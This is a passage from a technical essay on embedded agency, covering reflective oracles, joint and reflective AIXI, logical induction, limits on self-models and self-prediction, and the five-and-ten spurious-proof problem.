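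*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* observes that two extreme lists avoid the difficulty but are of little use. If the list contains only the strategies of one equilibrium, it includes every best reply, but the players have nothing to learn. If it contains every strategy, it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy a positive probability. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the problem of finding a rich list between these extremes in 1993, and it became known as the grain of truth problem.

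### An echo that joint AIXI can fail to learn

No lower semicomputable universe contains the computation that produces joint AIXI's actions, so all of its hypotheses may be false about those actions. Wyeth and Hutter used the example of the lamp that follows the button to show that this can also spoil its predictions of percepts.

Their proof uses a theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about binary sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. If we read the odd bits as presses and the even bits as lamp readings, the theorem says that for some sequence of presses

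$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \xi_U(s_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)<1\qquad\text{although } s_t=a_t \text{ at every step,}$$

where $\xi_U$ is the joint mixture. In other words, there is some number below 1, say 0.9, such that the mixture's probability for the correct reading falls below it again and again. After 66 such readings, the probability that the mixture has given to the whole run of readings is below $0.9^{66}$, or about 1/1000, and it goes on shrinking towards zero.

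The remedy is to normalise the mixture, rescaling its probabilities at each step so that they add up to one:

$$\hat\xi_U(s\mid h)=\frac{\xi_U(s\mid h)}{\sum_{s'}\xi_U(s'\mid h)}$$

In a deterministic environment, the normalised mixture's probability for the correct percept converges to 1, whatever the actions are. Normalising doesn't change the ratio between "on" and "off", so the original mixture's probability for the wrong reading must also shrink to zero. Its probability for the correct reading fails to converge to 1 because the mixture is a semimeasure, whose probabilities can sum to less than 1. Joint AIXI therefore learns which way the lamp will go, but it keeps giving a substantial probability to there being no next reading at all.

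No one yet knows whether normalising also works for random environments, such as a lamp that follows the button 90% of the time. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

The failure requires an adversary to choose the presses, and joint AIXI may never make such choices itself. Wyeth and Hutter allow for an adversary because they know of no useful guarantee about actions that come from outside the hypothesis class. Wyeth adds that predicting its own actions poorly might not matter much to an agent that plans every later move itself, since it only needs to know how percepts depend on actions. Poor predictions matter more to an agent that looks one step ahead, because it judges an action by what it expects to do afterwards. No theorem guarantees that a joint mixture without an oracle will predict those later actions correctly.

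### An oracle that can toss a coin

Kusum's ladder of ever stronger oracles applies only to oracles with fixed answers. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) let the oracle answer some questions at random. They wanted a foundation for game theory in which the other players are an ordinary part of the environment.

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with a probability greater than $p$?" The program may toss coins, and it may also consult the same oracle. The oracle follows these rules:

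1. If $T$ outputs 1 with a probability above $p$, the oracle answers yes.
2. If $T$ outputs 1 with a probability below $p$, the oracle answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. (The program can query the oracle about itself because a program can reconstruct its own text.) Let $z$ be the probability that the oracle returns yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-z$. If $1-z$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always return yes, and the program would never output 1. If $1-z$ were below 1/2, the oracle would always return no, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $z=1/2$, and the oracle must return yes or no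 at random with equal probability. If the query uses a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle must return yes with probability 0.7, so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

An agent that gives each of the contrary program's outputs a probability of 1/2 is now right about the program, whereas the agent facing the contrary lamp was always wrong. But this doesn't let anyone predict what the program will do on a given run.

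The oracle also deals with programs that may never produce an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle answers every question about it as if it output 1 with some fixed probability $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5. An agent can find $q$ by repeatedly halving the range, asking first whether $q$ is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. After ten questions it knows $q$ to within about a thousandth. With the oracle's help, every program therefore defines probabilities that add up to one.

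### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle's answers depend on what programs do, and what the programs do depends on the oracle's answers. It isn't obvious that any set of answers can satisfy the rules for all programs at once. The proof that one does treats the problem as a search for a fixed point:

1. Write down a proposed oracle as a table that gives the chance of a yes for every question. Write a second table that gives, for every program at every stage of its run, the chance that it will output 1.
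2. Work out from these tables what their entries should be. If a program is about to toss a coin, its entry should be the average of the entries for the two stages that could follow. If it is about to consult the oracle, the average should be weighted by the oracle's chance of a yes. The entry for a question should be 1 if the program's chance of outputting 1 is above $p$ and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any entry will do.
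3. Look for a pair of tables that is among the acceptable results of its own calculation. The first table in that pair is a reflective oracle.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists use to prove that games have equilibria, guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires, among other things, that a blend of two acceptable results is also acceptable, which is why the oracle has to be able to randomise. For the contrary program, only the number $z$ matters. If $z$ is below 1/2, then $z$ should be 1; if it is above 1/2, it should be 0; and at 1/2 it may be anything. A graph of what $z$ should be against $z$ stays at 1 until $z=1/2$, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. The vertical drop crosses the diagonal, where the two quantities are equal, at $z=1/2$. If $z$ could only be 0 or 1, neither value would work, because 0 would require 1 and 1 would require 0.

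Fallenstein and colleagues proved this for programs that output single bits. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* extends the proof to any finite set of symbols.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable by giving an algorithm for finding one, which a fixed-point theorem doesn't provide. The algorithm builds the table of answers level by level. At level $k$, it has provisional answers to the first $k$ questions, each rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs those questions are about for $k$ steps with those answers and checks whether any answer already breaks the rules. If none does, it moves to the next level. If every continuation fails, it backtracks and changes an earlier answer.

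For the contrary program, the algorithm keeps a firm "no" only until it has run the program long enough to get the output 1. Each level has finitely many options, so the algorithm can return to it only finitely often. Every answer therefore settles eventually, though nobody can tell when.

A reflective oracle is weaker than one might expect because it answers some questions at random. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide which programs halt using any reflective oracle it is given. The random answers don't contain the information the program would need.

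### Putting the planner on the list

Leike and colleagues show that if an agent's hypotheses are all the programs that can consult one particular reflective oracle, the agent is itself one of those programs.

They first show that the class contains a predictor at least as good as the Bayesian mixture. A program can add up the weighted predictions of all the others, but to update the weights it must also divide by the probability it gave to the history so far. It gets this number by querying the oracle about itself. The query concerns a shorter history than the current one, so the calculation isn't circular.

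The planner also has to choose the best action. A program with the oracle can estimate the value $V^*$ of each action as closely as it likes, but if two actions are exactly equal in value, no estimate will ever reveal it. Leike and colleagues avoid comparing the estimates. They construct a program $T$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V^*(h,\text{press})-V^*(h,\text{leave})+1}{2}$$

and ask the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. If pressing is worth 0.7 and leaving the button alone is worth 0.4, $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent presses. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is fine. One question is enough to choose a best action, so the whole planner is a program that consults the oracle. It has been on the list from the start.

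In the prisoner's dilemma, adding a policy to the list changed the best reply. Here, the fixed list of programs needs no additions, and the oracle's answers make the programs' predictions about one another consistent.

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015) had already used the oracle to define a reflective AIXI, because ordinary AIXI can't accurately model an AIXI opponent. Wyeth and Hutter point out that there is no longer any reason to treat the agent's own actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

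The same construction gives Self-AIXI a grain of truth, meaning that its own policy is in the class of policies it considers. Self-AIXI has one mixture over policies and another over environments, so both have to use the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* introduces an oracle for this purpose, which tracks whether a program is supposed to produce an action or a percept and assigns any missing probability to symbols of the right kind. Meulemans and colleagues prove a corresponding result for universes. If embedded Bayesian agents with this kind of oracle interact in an environment that a program can run using the oracle, the resulting universe is among the agents' hypotheses.

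Kusum's results go further, because they hold even if an adversary does choose the actions. Let $\xi^O$ be the reflective mixture over whole histories, and consider a hypothesis that borrows most of its predictions from it. This hypothesis gives each press the same probability as $\xi^O$ does, but is certain that the lamp will follow the button. Since programs can find out the predictions of $\xi^O$ from the oracle, this hypothesis is on the list too. The total loss of $\xi^O$ can therefore exceed the hypothesis's loss by at most some fixed number of bits $c$. The two predictors lose exactly the same amount on the presses, which cancels out, and the hypothesis loses nothing on the lamp. What remains is

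$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\xi^O(s_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}\le c\qquad\text{for every } n \text{ and every sequence of presses.}$$

If $c$ is 30 bits, the agent can give the correct reading a probability of 1/2 or less at most 30 times in its life. This argument doesn't apply to the ordinary joint mixture, because the programs on its list have no access to its predictions. Kusum also covers rules that allow for chance. If the rule is that the lamp follows the button between 85% and 95% of the time, the agent's predictions approach that range with probability one, as long as the rule holds.

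### Players who mustn't be predictable

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players chose by fixed rules and each could predict the other, the second player would be in the position of the contrary program. Theorems by John Nachbar, and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, had suggested that no rich class of policies would let players both predict each other and reply well.

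*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* explains why these theorems do not apply to the reflective class. Nachbar's result assumes that for every randomising policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy whose actions the randomising policy always takes with at least some minimum probability. Here the diagonal argument helps by showing that the reflective class lacks this property. The class contains a policy that, at step $t$, queries the oracle about program number $t$ and takes the other action. Every deterministic policy in the class has some number, and at that step the contrary policy never takes the same action.

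For their result, Foster and Young add small random amounts to the rewards, so that two actions almost never have exactly equal value and the players have no reason to randomise. Their argument doesn't apply here because the class is countable, so it can't include arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards. The oracle's choices about programs that never halt also affect the players' exact beliefs, and can make two actions equal in value. If the players know that they are playing a repeated game of this kind, their play eventually comes close to an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing each side about half the time.

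This requires the players to know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which they don't. One player repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the other always shows heads and wins one third. Either could win every round against such an opponent. But each may have a prior under which any change in its behaviour would probably lead to zero reward forever, so neither changes. Both have a grain of truth, and both learn to predict the results of what they actually do.

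Self-AIXI has a similar weakness. Catt and colleagues conjectured that their assumption about avoided actions would hold for any reasonable class of hypotheses, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that it can fail even for a simplicity prior. For any fixed number of steps that the agent looks ahead, there is a computable environment and a choice of universal machine for which the agent never settles on the plan that is best by its own beliefs, even though its own behaviour is among its hypotheses. The swimmer on the island can correctly predict everything it does and still be wrong about whether it would swim. Agents that look further and further ahead over time avoid the problem.

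### An oracle for a single mixture

When a program never produces an output, a reflective oracle distributes the missing probability arbitrarily, and those arbitrary numbers become part of the agent's predictions. Meulemans and colleagues dislike this feature, so they propose another device, the Reflective Universal Inductor (RUI).

The RUI is a mixture $\rho$ over all universes whose programs can query an oracle that answers questions only about $\rho$. A program can query whether, after history $h$, $\rho$ assigns a probability greater than $p$ to the next bit being $b$. The definition is again circular, since $\rho$ averages over programs that query the oracle about $\rho$. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent version exists for every suitable prior, but they don't know whether there is only one.

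Suppose the agent puts half of its weight on a universe where the lamp is about to turn on, and the other half on a universe that is stuck in an endless loop. A reflective oracle might complete the second universe as if the lamp were about to turn off, which gives "off" a probability of 1/2. Under the RUI, "off" has probability zero and half of the total probability is missing, as in Solomonoff's original theory.

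| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about | any program with access to it | one mixture over all such programs |
| Programs that never output | missing probability goes to 0 or 1 | missing probability stays missing |
| Agents' priors | may differ | all the same |
| Questions before each output | no limit | a limit that the program sets in advance |
| Planning | exact, with an infinite horizon | approximate, with a finite horizon |

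The limit on questions makes exact planning impossible, because comparing two actions exactly can require infinitely many answers. An RUI agent therefore looks a finite number of steps ahead and accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. Over time, the horizon can lengthen and the margin can shrink. Meulemans and colleagues prove that universes containing such agents are in the RUI's hypothesis class, so these agents have a grain of truth as well.

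The RUI's advantage is mostly conceptual. Meulemans and colleagues concede that an agent with a reflective oracle still converges to accurate predictions, and its total loss is still limited, despite the arbitrary numbers. They like the RUI partly because its oracle corresponds directly to the agent's prediction model, which in practical systems is a trained network.

### What depends on the oracle

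Some programs have more than one consistent behaviour. Consider a program that queries a reflective oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes is correct about this program, and so is one that always answers no. The oracle can also answer yes or no with equal probability, which makes the program's output a fair coin flip. The text of such a program therefore doesn't determine what it will do, and an agent that consults one reflective oracle may be wrong about a program that consults a different one.

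Oracles can differ greatly in what they let a program compute. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* notes that for any probability distribution over sequences, however hard to compute, there is some reflective oracle with which a program can compute it. An opponent with the right oracle could therefore behave in ways that are missing from the agent's list of hypotheses. The theorems about several agents assume that they all share one oracle, which the paper describes as hard to justify. It speculates that members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind might come close enough to sharing one.

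For one agent predicting itself, the assumption is much easier to accept, because the agent can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about its environment. The environment doesn't have to use the oracle. For example, an ordinary computable lamp is in the class whichever oracle the agent has.

The self-knowledge that the theorems provide is also limited to behaviour. One universe on the list might produce the robot's actions with a bare planning program, while another simulates the robot's circuit board in full detail and produces the same actions and percepts with the same probabilities. No history can change the agent's relative confidence in these two universes from what it was in the prior. The agent can therefore predict itself perfectly without learning what it is made of. Its calculations also assume a working oracle, even when it considers a universe in which a magnet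 has wrecked the robot.

Finally, these agents have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, because it is then unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own program. They still think highly of the approach, since a limit-computable oracle gives reflective AIXI an anytime algorithm.

Unlike AIXI, a real robot runs an ordinary program, so its behaviour is on the list of computable policies. But by the diagonal argument, no ordinary program can learn to predict every policy on that list. The robot therefore has to use a shorter list or a rougher method (logical induction is one proposal), and its own policy may be among those left out.

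## Does a self-model have to be as large as the agent?

A self-model also takes up room, and MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an online instalment of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, argues that an agent doesn't have enough room for a fully detailed one: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The agent is part of the world, so a model of the world in every detail has to include the agent in every detail. The part that describes the agent is then as big as the whole agent, but the agent has to store it along with everything else it knows.

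Suppose a robot has ten bits of memory, which gives it 1,024 possible memory states. Its motor is on or off, and so is the lamp in front of it, which makes 4,096 combinations of memory, motor and lamp. A complete record of the present would need a different memory state for each combination, but the robot has only a quarter that many. More memory doesn't help, because every new bit is also one more thing to record.

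The ten bits do distinguish all 1,024 of their own states, but only in the trivial sense that any object's state records itself. The counting argument becomes a problem only when the same bits must also record something else. It also assumes that the robot needs an exact record of its present state, whatever that state is. The robot might instead need to represent its own program or predict what it will do next.

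### A program that contains its own text

It may seem that a program can't contain its own text, because the copy would have to contain a copy, and so on for ever. But this Python program prints exactly itself:

```
s = 'print("s = %r\\nexec(s)" % s)'
exec(s)
```

The first line stores text under the name `s`, and the second line runs that text as a program. The text is an instruction to print "s = ", then the contents of `s` in quotation marks, then "exec(s)" on a new line. The text contains only a marker (`%r`) where the copy will go, so there is no endless series of copies.

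Programmers call such a program a quine. The text in `s` doesn't have to print anything. It can put the whole program's text together in the same way and then do something else with it, such as count its characters or search for proofs about it. This costs about forty extra characters, however long the rest of the program is. The general result is Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938. Take any computable procedure $f$ that works on a program's text and an input $y$. Then some program $e$ does to every input what $f$ would do if it were given $e$'s own text:

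$$\varphi_e(y)=f(e,y)\quad\text{for every } y,$$

where $\varphi_e(y)$ is the output of program $e$ on input $y$. Demski and Garrabrant rely on quining in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent's program and the universe's program each refer to the other.

A robot can store an exact description of its own program in almost no memory. Its hardware design often takes little memory too, because a memory chip repeats the same small circuit a billion times. These descriptions leave out the memory's current contents, and the counting argument still applies to those.

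### Knowing the text without knowing the output

A program that has its own source code still can't, in general, predict its own output. If its first step is to run a copy of itself to the end, the copy must first run another copy, and so on, so none of them ever finishes. (MIRI describes the same loop for two players who each try to run the other's program.) Some programs are easy to predict, such as one that always ends by printing "left", but by the diagonal argument, no procedure can predict every program.

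Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces it with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. You know which algorithm the computer runs, but you may be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss you didn't see, and you would have to look at the coin to find out. Or the computer may be working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which you could settle just by thinking for longer.

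Bayesian agents can't be uncertain in the second way. Let $\phi$ be a true mathematical claim, such as that a certain program outputs "left". Since $\phi$ is true in any case, $1+1=2$ implies $\phi$. By the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so the agent must be as certain of $\phi$ as it is of $1+1=2$. A Bayesian robot that knows its own deterministic program and its input must already be certain of its output.

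This also interferes with ordinary learning. Bayes' rule rescales each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened. If one of the robot's hypotheses is "I am running this program", and the robot hasn't had time to run the program, it doesn't know how much to rescale that hypothesis. Starting with a prior over mathematical claims and conditioning on each theorem as it is proved doesn't solve the problem. MIRI points out that, because of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a rich enough theory. Such a prior contains no correct hypothesis, and its probabilities swing back and forth, as they did for the agent with two false theories about a fair lamp.

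Garrabrant and colleagues drop strict Bayesian updating and use a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence on day $n$, written $\mathbb P_n$, is the share's price that day. A slow process of deduction keeps proving theorems as the market runs. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition. For example, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a far-off digit of π being 7, if there's no quick way to predict such digits.

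A logical inductor can have beliefs about its own beliefs, because its probabilities are the output of a computation like any other. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". Traders would buy it if the price were clearly lower, since it would then be true, and sell it if the price were clearly higher, since it would then be false. The price of such sentences converges to 50 cents over time. A reflective oracle deals with the same kind of paradox by answering at random.

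Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor's present beliefs come to agree with what it expects to believe later. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence it considers on day $n$, from a list that is easy to generate, and let $f(n)$ be a later day, possibly a very distant one such as day $2^n$. With $\mathbb E_n$ for what it expects on day $n$,

$$\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)-\mathbb E_n\big[\mathbb P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big]\to 0$$

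If the inductor assigns equal probability to its later probability being 0.9 or 0.3, its present probability should be about 0.6. It can't yet compute the later probability, since doing so might take far more time than it has.

A further theorem, called self-trust, concerns whether the later beliefs deserve to be followed:

$$\mathbb E_n\big[\phi_n\cdot I_p\big]\;\gtrsim\;p\cdot\mathbb E_n\big[I_p\big]$$

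Here $\phi_n$ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if not, and $I_p$ is 1 if the later probability is clearly above $p$, 0 if it is $p$ or less, and something in between if it is only just above. The sign $\gtrsim$ allows for an error that shrinks to zero. Roughly, the inductor now assigns the sentence a probability of at least about 90%, conditional on its later probability for that sentence being above 90%.

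The blurred edge of $I_p$ is necessary. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why with a liar sentence about the later self, "on day $f(n)$, the probability of this sentence will be below 1/2". Suppose the present self could condition on the exact later probability, and that it was 0.4999. The present self would then be certain, correctly, that the sentence was true, while the later self still gave it probability 0.4999. The present self can't outdo the later one in this way if it has access only to the approximate value.

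This is a formal version of part of Vingean reflection, in which an agent trusts a future self that it can't predict exactly. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources badly and doesn't make decisions. Its good properties appear only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, so the theorems don't guarantee that a robot could rely on its self-model in the near future.

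### What an observer can't tell from inside

Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random. The proof is about measurement, and a logical inductor doesn't have to measure anything.

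The proof assumes that whatever the observer has learned is recorded in its own state. Let $r(u)$ be the observer's state when the whole system is in state $u$. If two different states $u$ and $u'$ have $r(u)=r(u')$, the observer can't tell them apart. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), at least one such pair exists whenever the system contains anything besides the observer. In the classical case, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole, as in the earlier count of memory, motor and lamp. The theorem doesn't establish how many states the observer confuses, or whether the differences between them matter to it.

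Better access to its own state wouldn't necessarily let an observer learn more about other things. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) study a deterministic world of classical particles, each with a position and a momentum. An observer in this world is a group of particles, and some chosen feature of their state serves as its record. To measure something, the observer must physically interact with it. Even if the record is the observer's entire state, an observer with only partial information about the initial state of its equipment can learn at most half of another system's variables. They also find that an observer with full access to its own state can still face a limit if its measurements must give the same result when repeated. Both results depend on which interactions this world allows, so they don't necessarily apply to a robot with a camera.

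*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) assumes much less about the world. Let $U$ be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics permit, whatever those laws are. An inference device is a pair of functions on $U$. The setup $X(u)$ gives the device's configuration in history $u$, including the question it is asked. The conclusion $Y(u)$ is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device must give each answer in at least one history.

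Let $\Gamma$ be some fact about the universe that can take at least two values, such as whether the lamp is on at noon. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ such that

$$X(u)=x\;\Rightarrow\;\big(Y(u)=1\iff\Gamma(u)=\gamma\big)\quad\text{for every history } u$$

In other words, someone can set up the device so that it is guaranteed to answer "is the value $\gamma$?" correctly. The definition is broad enough to count answers that are right by accident.

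No device can infer its own conclusion, because it would need a setup for the question "is your answer no?" under which it answers yes exactly when it answers no. The same argument also works for questions that don't mention the device. Suppose a robot is in a universe where each state fixes all earlier and later ones. Consider every state at eleven o'clock in which the robot is answering "yes", and let $V$ be the set of states these become by noon. At ten o'clock, someone asks the robot whether the universe will be outside $V$ at noon. If the robot answers "yes" at eleven, the universe will be inside $V$, and if it answers "no", the universe will be outside $V$, so either answer is wrong. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong to think that a vast enough intellect could predict the whole future of such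 a universe.

A second device can sometimes infer what the first one can't, but two devices can't always do this for each other. Suppose any setup of one device is compatible with any setup of the other. If each could infer the other's conclusion, we could ask the first whether the second will say yes, and the second whether the first will say no. The first would then have to give the same answer as the second, and the second would have to give the opposite answer to the first, which is impossible.

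These results hold for devices of any size and computing power, even if the setup includes the correct answer or the device answers after the event. However, they rule out only being correct in every history consistent with the setup, so a robot that is wrong in one history out of a million doesn't contradict them. A robot may also be able to predict some of its own actions infallibly, such as whether it will turn left, unless someone has wired it to turn left exactly when it answers that it won't. In a similar example from MIRI, a road crew looks at your map of the road they are building and then deliberately builds the road differently.

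### A model that gets smaller when the agent is added

In the hidden-bit example of Baltieri and colleagues, adding the agent to a model of the world makes the model smaller, contrary to the size argument's assumption that it would grow.

Their environment model predicts observations from actions, their agent model predicts actions from observations, and their joint model predicts both together. To measure the size of each, they group histories that lead to the same predictions. For the environment model, histories $h$ and $h'$ belong together if

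$$\Pr(\text{future observations}\mid\text{future actions},h)=\Pr(\text{future observations}\mid\text{future actions},h')$$

for every possible sequence of future actions. The number of groups is the number of states in the smallest model of that kind that predicts as well as possible, provided that each action and observation determines the model's next state.

Action 0 replaces the hidden bit with a fresh coin toss, action 1 keeps it, and the observation is a copy of the bit that is wrong 10% of the time. After a toss and an observation of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.9. Each time the agent then keeps the bit and observes 1 again, the odds multiply by nine, from 9 to 81 to 729 and so on. Each of these beliefs gives a different prediction for the next observation, because if the agent keeps the bit, it will observe 1 with probability $0.1+0.8p$, where $p$ is the probability that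 the bit is 1. The environment model therefore needs infinitely many states.

Now connect the environment to a controller with three memory states, or modes. In the first, it tosses the bit. In the second, it keeps the bit, then moves to the third mode if it observes a 1 and returns to the first if it observes a 0. In the third mode it keeps the bit once more and then returns to the first. The joint model has five states:

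| Controller's mode | Probability that the bit is 1 | Next action | Chance of observing 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | doesn't matter | toss | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.9 | keep | 0.82 |
| Second | 0.1 | keep | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.988 | keep | 0.89 |
| Third | 0.5 | keep | 0.50 |

The bit's value doesn't matter in the first mode because the controller is about to replace it. The controller never keeps the bit for longer runs, so the model doesn't need to include the beliefs those runs would lead to.

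Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions that this controller might take. Given any other action, it outputs a failure symbol from then on. The restricted agent model likewise covers only the observations that the environment might produce.

| Model | States in the example |
|---|---|
| Environment, any actions | infinitely many |
| Environment, only actions the controller takes | 6 |
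| Agent, any observations | 3 |
| Agent, only observations that can occur | 4 |
| Joint | 5 |

The sixth state of the restricted environment model and the fourth state of the restricted agent model represent failure. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model always determines the restricted environment model, which has at most one more state than the joint model. There is no such general rule for the unrestricted models. With some extra assumptions, the number of states in the joint model is at most the product of the numbers in the environment and agent models, but that bound doesn't help here because one of those two models has infinitely many states.

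The controller can't keep track of a five-state model with only three memory states, which a defender of the size argument could raise as an objection. But we could build a controller that behaves identically and has five memory states, one for each row of the table. Its memory would then contain all the information from the past that helps predict its own future actions and observations. It would also need to store the table, which is fixed and short. The model would describe all of the controller's behaviour without describing its circuits.

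The small model limits planning. A robot with this restricted model can't work out what would happen if it kept the bit ten times in a row, because the model returns only the failure symbol. To compare that plan with its usual one, the robot needs the environment model or an approximation to it, and the environment model has infinitely many states.

### Exact, compressed and approximate self-models

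A self-model has to be as large as the agent if it must record the agent's whole present state exactly, and the agent must be able to record any state it might be in and anything else as well. An exact description of the agent's program doesn't have to be that large. The size of a model that predicts the agent's behaviour exactly depends on how many differences in the past affect the future, and this number may be far smaller than the number of hardware states. Even if such a model fits in memory, the agent may not be able to compute the predictions in time, and more memory may not help.

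A compressed record of the present state works only for some states. Fewer than $2^{n-k}$ binary descriptions are more than $k$ bits shorter than an $n$-bit memory, so fewer than one memory state in $2^k$ can be compressed by more than $k$ bits. With $k=20$, this is fewer than one in a million. But a robot's memory isn't a random string. If its log repeats "wheel gripped" for a million steps, a single line can replace the log, and the robot may have room for an exact record of itself and the lamp. Once camera noise fills the disk, the record may no longer fit.

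Approximate self-models have no comparable minimum size. The rule "I press the button nine times out of ten" takes only a few bits to store, however much memory the robot has. A Bayesian robot can learn such a rule from its own past behaviour, just as it learns about the lamp. It can't learn its own source code this way, because it can't apply Bayes' rule to a hypothesis whose consequences it hasn't yet worked out.

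## Choosing an action that one can also predict

A robot that knows it presses the button nine times out of ten can still work out what happens when it doesn't, by looking at the tenth time. It gets into difficulty if it learns that it always presses. To evaluate an action by conditioning on it, the robot sets aside every possibility in which it does something else and looks at what remains. If it is certain to press, nothing remains for the other action:

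$$P(\text{lamp on}\mid\text{leave})=\frac{P(\text{lamp on and leave})}{P(\text{leave})}=\frac{0}{0}$$

The robot can't compare the two actions, because only one of them has a value. A separated agent doesn't have this problem, since its actions are inputs without probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the problem is especially hard to avoid for a standard Bayesian agent that knows its own source code, because it is already certain of its next action.

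### The five-and-ten problem

Agents that reason with proofs instead of probabilities have a stranger version of the same problem. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. The situation consists of two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's text:

```
Agent:
    spend a long time looking for a proof that
        taking the 5 leads to x dollars and
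        taking the 10 leads to y dollars, with x greater than y
    if a proof turns up, take the 5
    otherwise, take the 10

Universe:
    if Agent takes the 10, pay 10 dollars
    if Agent takes the 5, pay 5 dollars
```

One would expect the search to fail, so that the agent takes the ten by default. But if the search runs long enough, the agent always takes the five. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. With $\Box X$ for "$X$ is provable", it is

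$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

In words, if you can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then you can prove $P$. (One might have hoped to prove "if this is provable, it is true" about every statement. The theorem implies that a consistent system can do so only for statements it can prove anyway.)

Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument then goes as follows:

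1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The universe pays 5 dollars, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
4. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true. The agent's proof system can reproduce steps 1 to 3, so it can prove this.
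5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent goes wrong by using the "if" of logic to answer the question "what would I get if I took the ten?" Once it can prove that it won't take the ten, it can prove any answer to that question. Everything it has proved is true, so it hasn't made a logical mistake, and thinking for longer wouldn't help.

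The example is slightly contrived, since the agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten when it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that looks for any proof of what each action leads to, shortest proofs first, and takes the better action. This agent takes the ten, because the legitimate proofs are very short here. But legitimate proofs get much longer as the universe gets harder to predict, while a spurious proof doesn't, so the agent finds the spurious proof first in a complicated enough universe.

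People can predict that they will take the ten and still take it. When asked what would happen if they took the five, they may even give an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind!" This is harmless because the answer is about the worse option. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option, so it never tries that option and never discovers the error.

### When the probability is merely small

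If an agent is never certain of its actions because its hardware might fail, the division is possible, but the result can still be badly wrong. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

To put numbers on this, suppose the left path is worth 5 to the robot, and the right path is worth 10 to a sound robot and 0 to a damaged one. Damage sends the robot to the right once in a million runs, and a sound robot goes right once in a billion. If the robot conditions on going right, the probability that it is damaged is

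$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6}+10^{-9}}\approx 0.999$$

The right path therefore seems to be worth about 0.01, and the robot keeps going left. In this probabilistic counterpart of the spurious proof, the robot avoids the better path because of what taking it would indicate.

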